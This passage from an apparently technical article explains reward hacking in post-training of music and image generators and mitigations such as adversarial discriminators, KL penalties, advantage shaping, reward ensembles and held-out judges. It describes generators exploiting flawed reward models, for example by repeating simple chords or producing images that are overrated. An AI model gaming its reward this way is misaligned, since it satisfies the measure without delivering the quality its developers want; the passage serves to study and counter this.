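A reward model can also improve too quickly, giving every generated output a low score and leaving the generator little to learn from. Wu, Brade and colleagues dealt with this in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which trains a program to play chords to a live melody. When they rewarded only harmony, the program repeated a few simple chords. They added a discriminator D, which compares the program's chord sequences with those in a dataset, and a second reward of −log(1 − D).

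After a short warm-up, the discriminator trains only while this reward averages more than 1 over the last three updates, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. Otherwise it stays frozen so the generator can catch up. The chords became more varied and fitted the melody better, both in simulations and in sessions with 12 expert musicians.

Using only current samples as negatives is risky. A retrained reward could stop detecting earlier faults, as discriminators did in Olsson and colleagues' tournaments, and the generator might start producing those faults again. Keeping some images from earlier stages among the negatives should help.

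Each update also changes the scale of the scores, so a developer needs a separate measure that stays fixed throughout training to tell whether the generator is improving.

### Limits on drift

A common and much cheaper safeguard is a penalty that keeps the generator close to its original version. The generator then maximises its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original distribution π₀. The ideal solution is

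π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β),

where r is the reward. With β = 0.5, an image that the reward model overrates by 1 becomes e² or about 7.4 times as common, relative to an image that it rates correctly. An image whose true quality is higher by 1 gains by exactly the same factor. A larger β reduces both effects, so the penalty limits the damage but cannot separate real improvements from false ones.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the original model but did not measurably raise the gold score. In Mao and colleagues' tests, Flow-GRPO with a penalty reached a PickScore of only 21.84, and its images looked worse than Adv-GRPO's. They found the penalty's strength hard to set, because the penalty prevents learning when it is strong enough to prevent reward hacking. Wu and colleagues also found a penalty insufficient by itself. A penalty can still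 help a developer stop training early, if an independent measure shows where to stop.

Some of the drift comes from the training algorithm, which can turn noise in the reward into a strong training signal. Many of these methods generate a group of images for each prompt, subtract the group's average reward from each image's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of four rewards. Rewards of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 and rewards of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 both become −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342, although differences as small as those in the second group may be pure noise.

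Their remedy drops the division within each group and raises the size of each difference from the average to a power 1 + γ, where γ is positive. With γ = 1, the widely spaced group in the example would have 100 times as much influence as the narrow one. The method then rescales the results across the whole batch to keep training stable. On FLUX.1-dev, it scored 0.67 on a test of whether the requested objects appear correctly, compared with 0.54 for the standard method with the same rewards. On an older, smaller model, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51. The method should help with random errors in the reward, but a consistent preference for saturated colours also produces large differences, which the method would amplify.

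### Ensembles and held-out judges

Combining reward models helps more when their errors are less correlated. In the example with S = Q + E, half of a winning image's excess score is real quality. If the developer averages two classifiers with independent errors, the share rises to two thirds. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises only to 53%.

Hong and colleagues' results fit this pattern. For the larger Janus-Pro, adding Grounding DINO to HPS raised the realism rating from 0.475 to 0.570, slightly above its value before training, but neither reward detects deformed objects, and the deformities remained. ArtifactReward contributed more because it targets them. A good way to extend an ensemble is therefore to inspect the highest-scoring images, find what is wrong with them, and add a reward that detects it. ArtifactReward used 200 labelled images, which take much less work to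 collect than a preference dataset. But it is a frozen classifier like the others, and with enough training a generator may produce defects that it does not detect.

Combining rewards also requires choosing their weights. Mao and colleagues tried combining PickScore with a reward for legible text. The generated text was as accurate as with the text reward alone, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below its value before training.

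All of these methods still need a judge that the generator did not train on. Effort served as that judge in the RealGen experiment, and the data control did in the molecule study. A judge is more informative if its training data and features differ from those of the reward. It also must not be used for any decision during development. If a developer uses the judge to pick the highest-scoring of 100 equally good versions of a generator, and its average score for each has a random error of 1 point, the chosen version will look about 2.5 points better than it is.

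The developer can use one judge to choose the version and another, preferably human, to report the result. For the final comparison between two generators, three expert votes on each of 100 prompts, as in the study by Mao and colleagues, are enough to detect a 70% preference.
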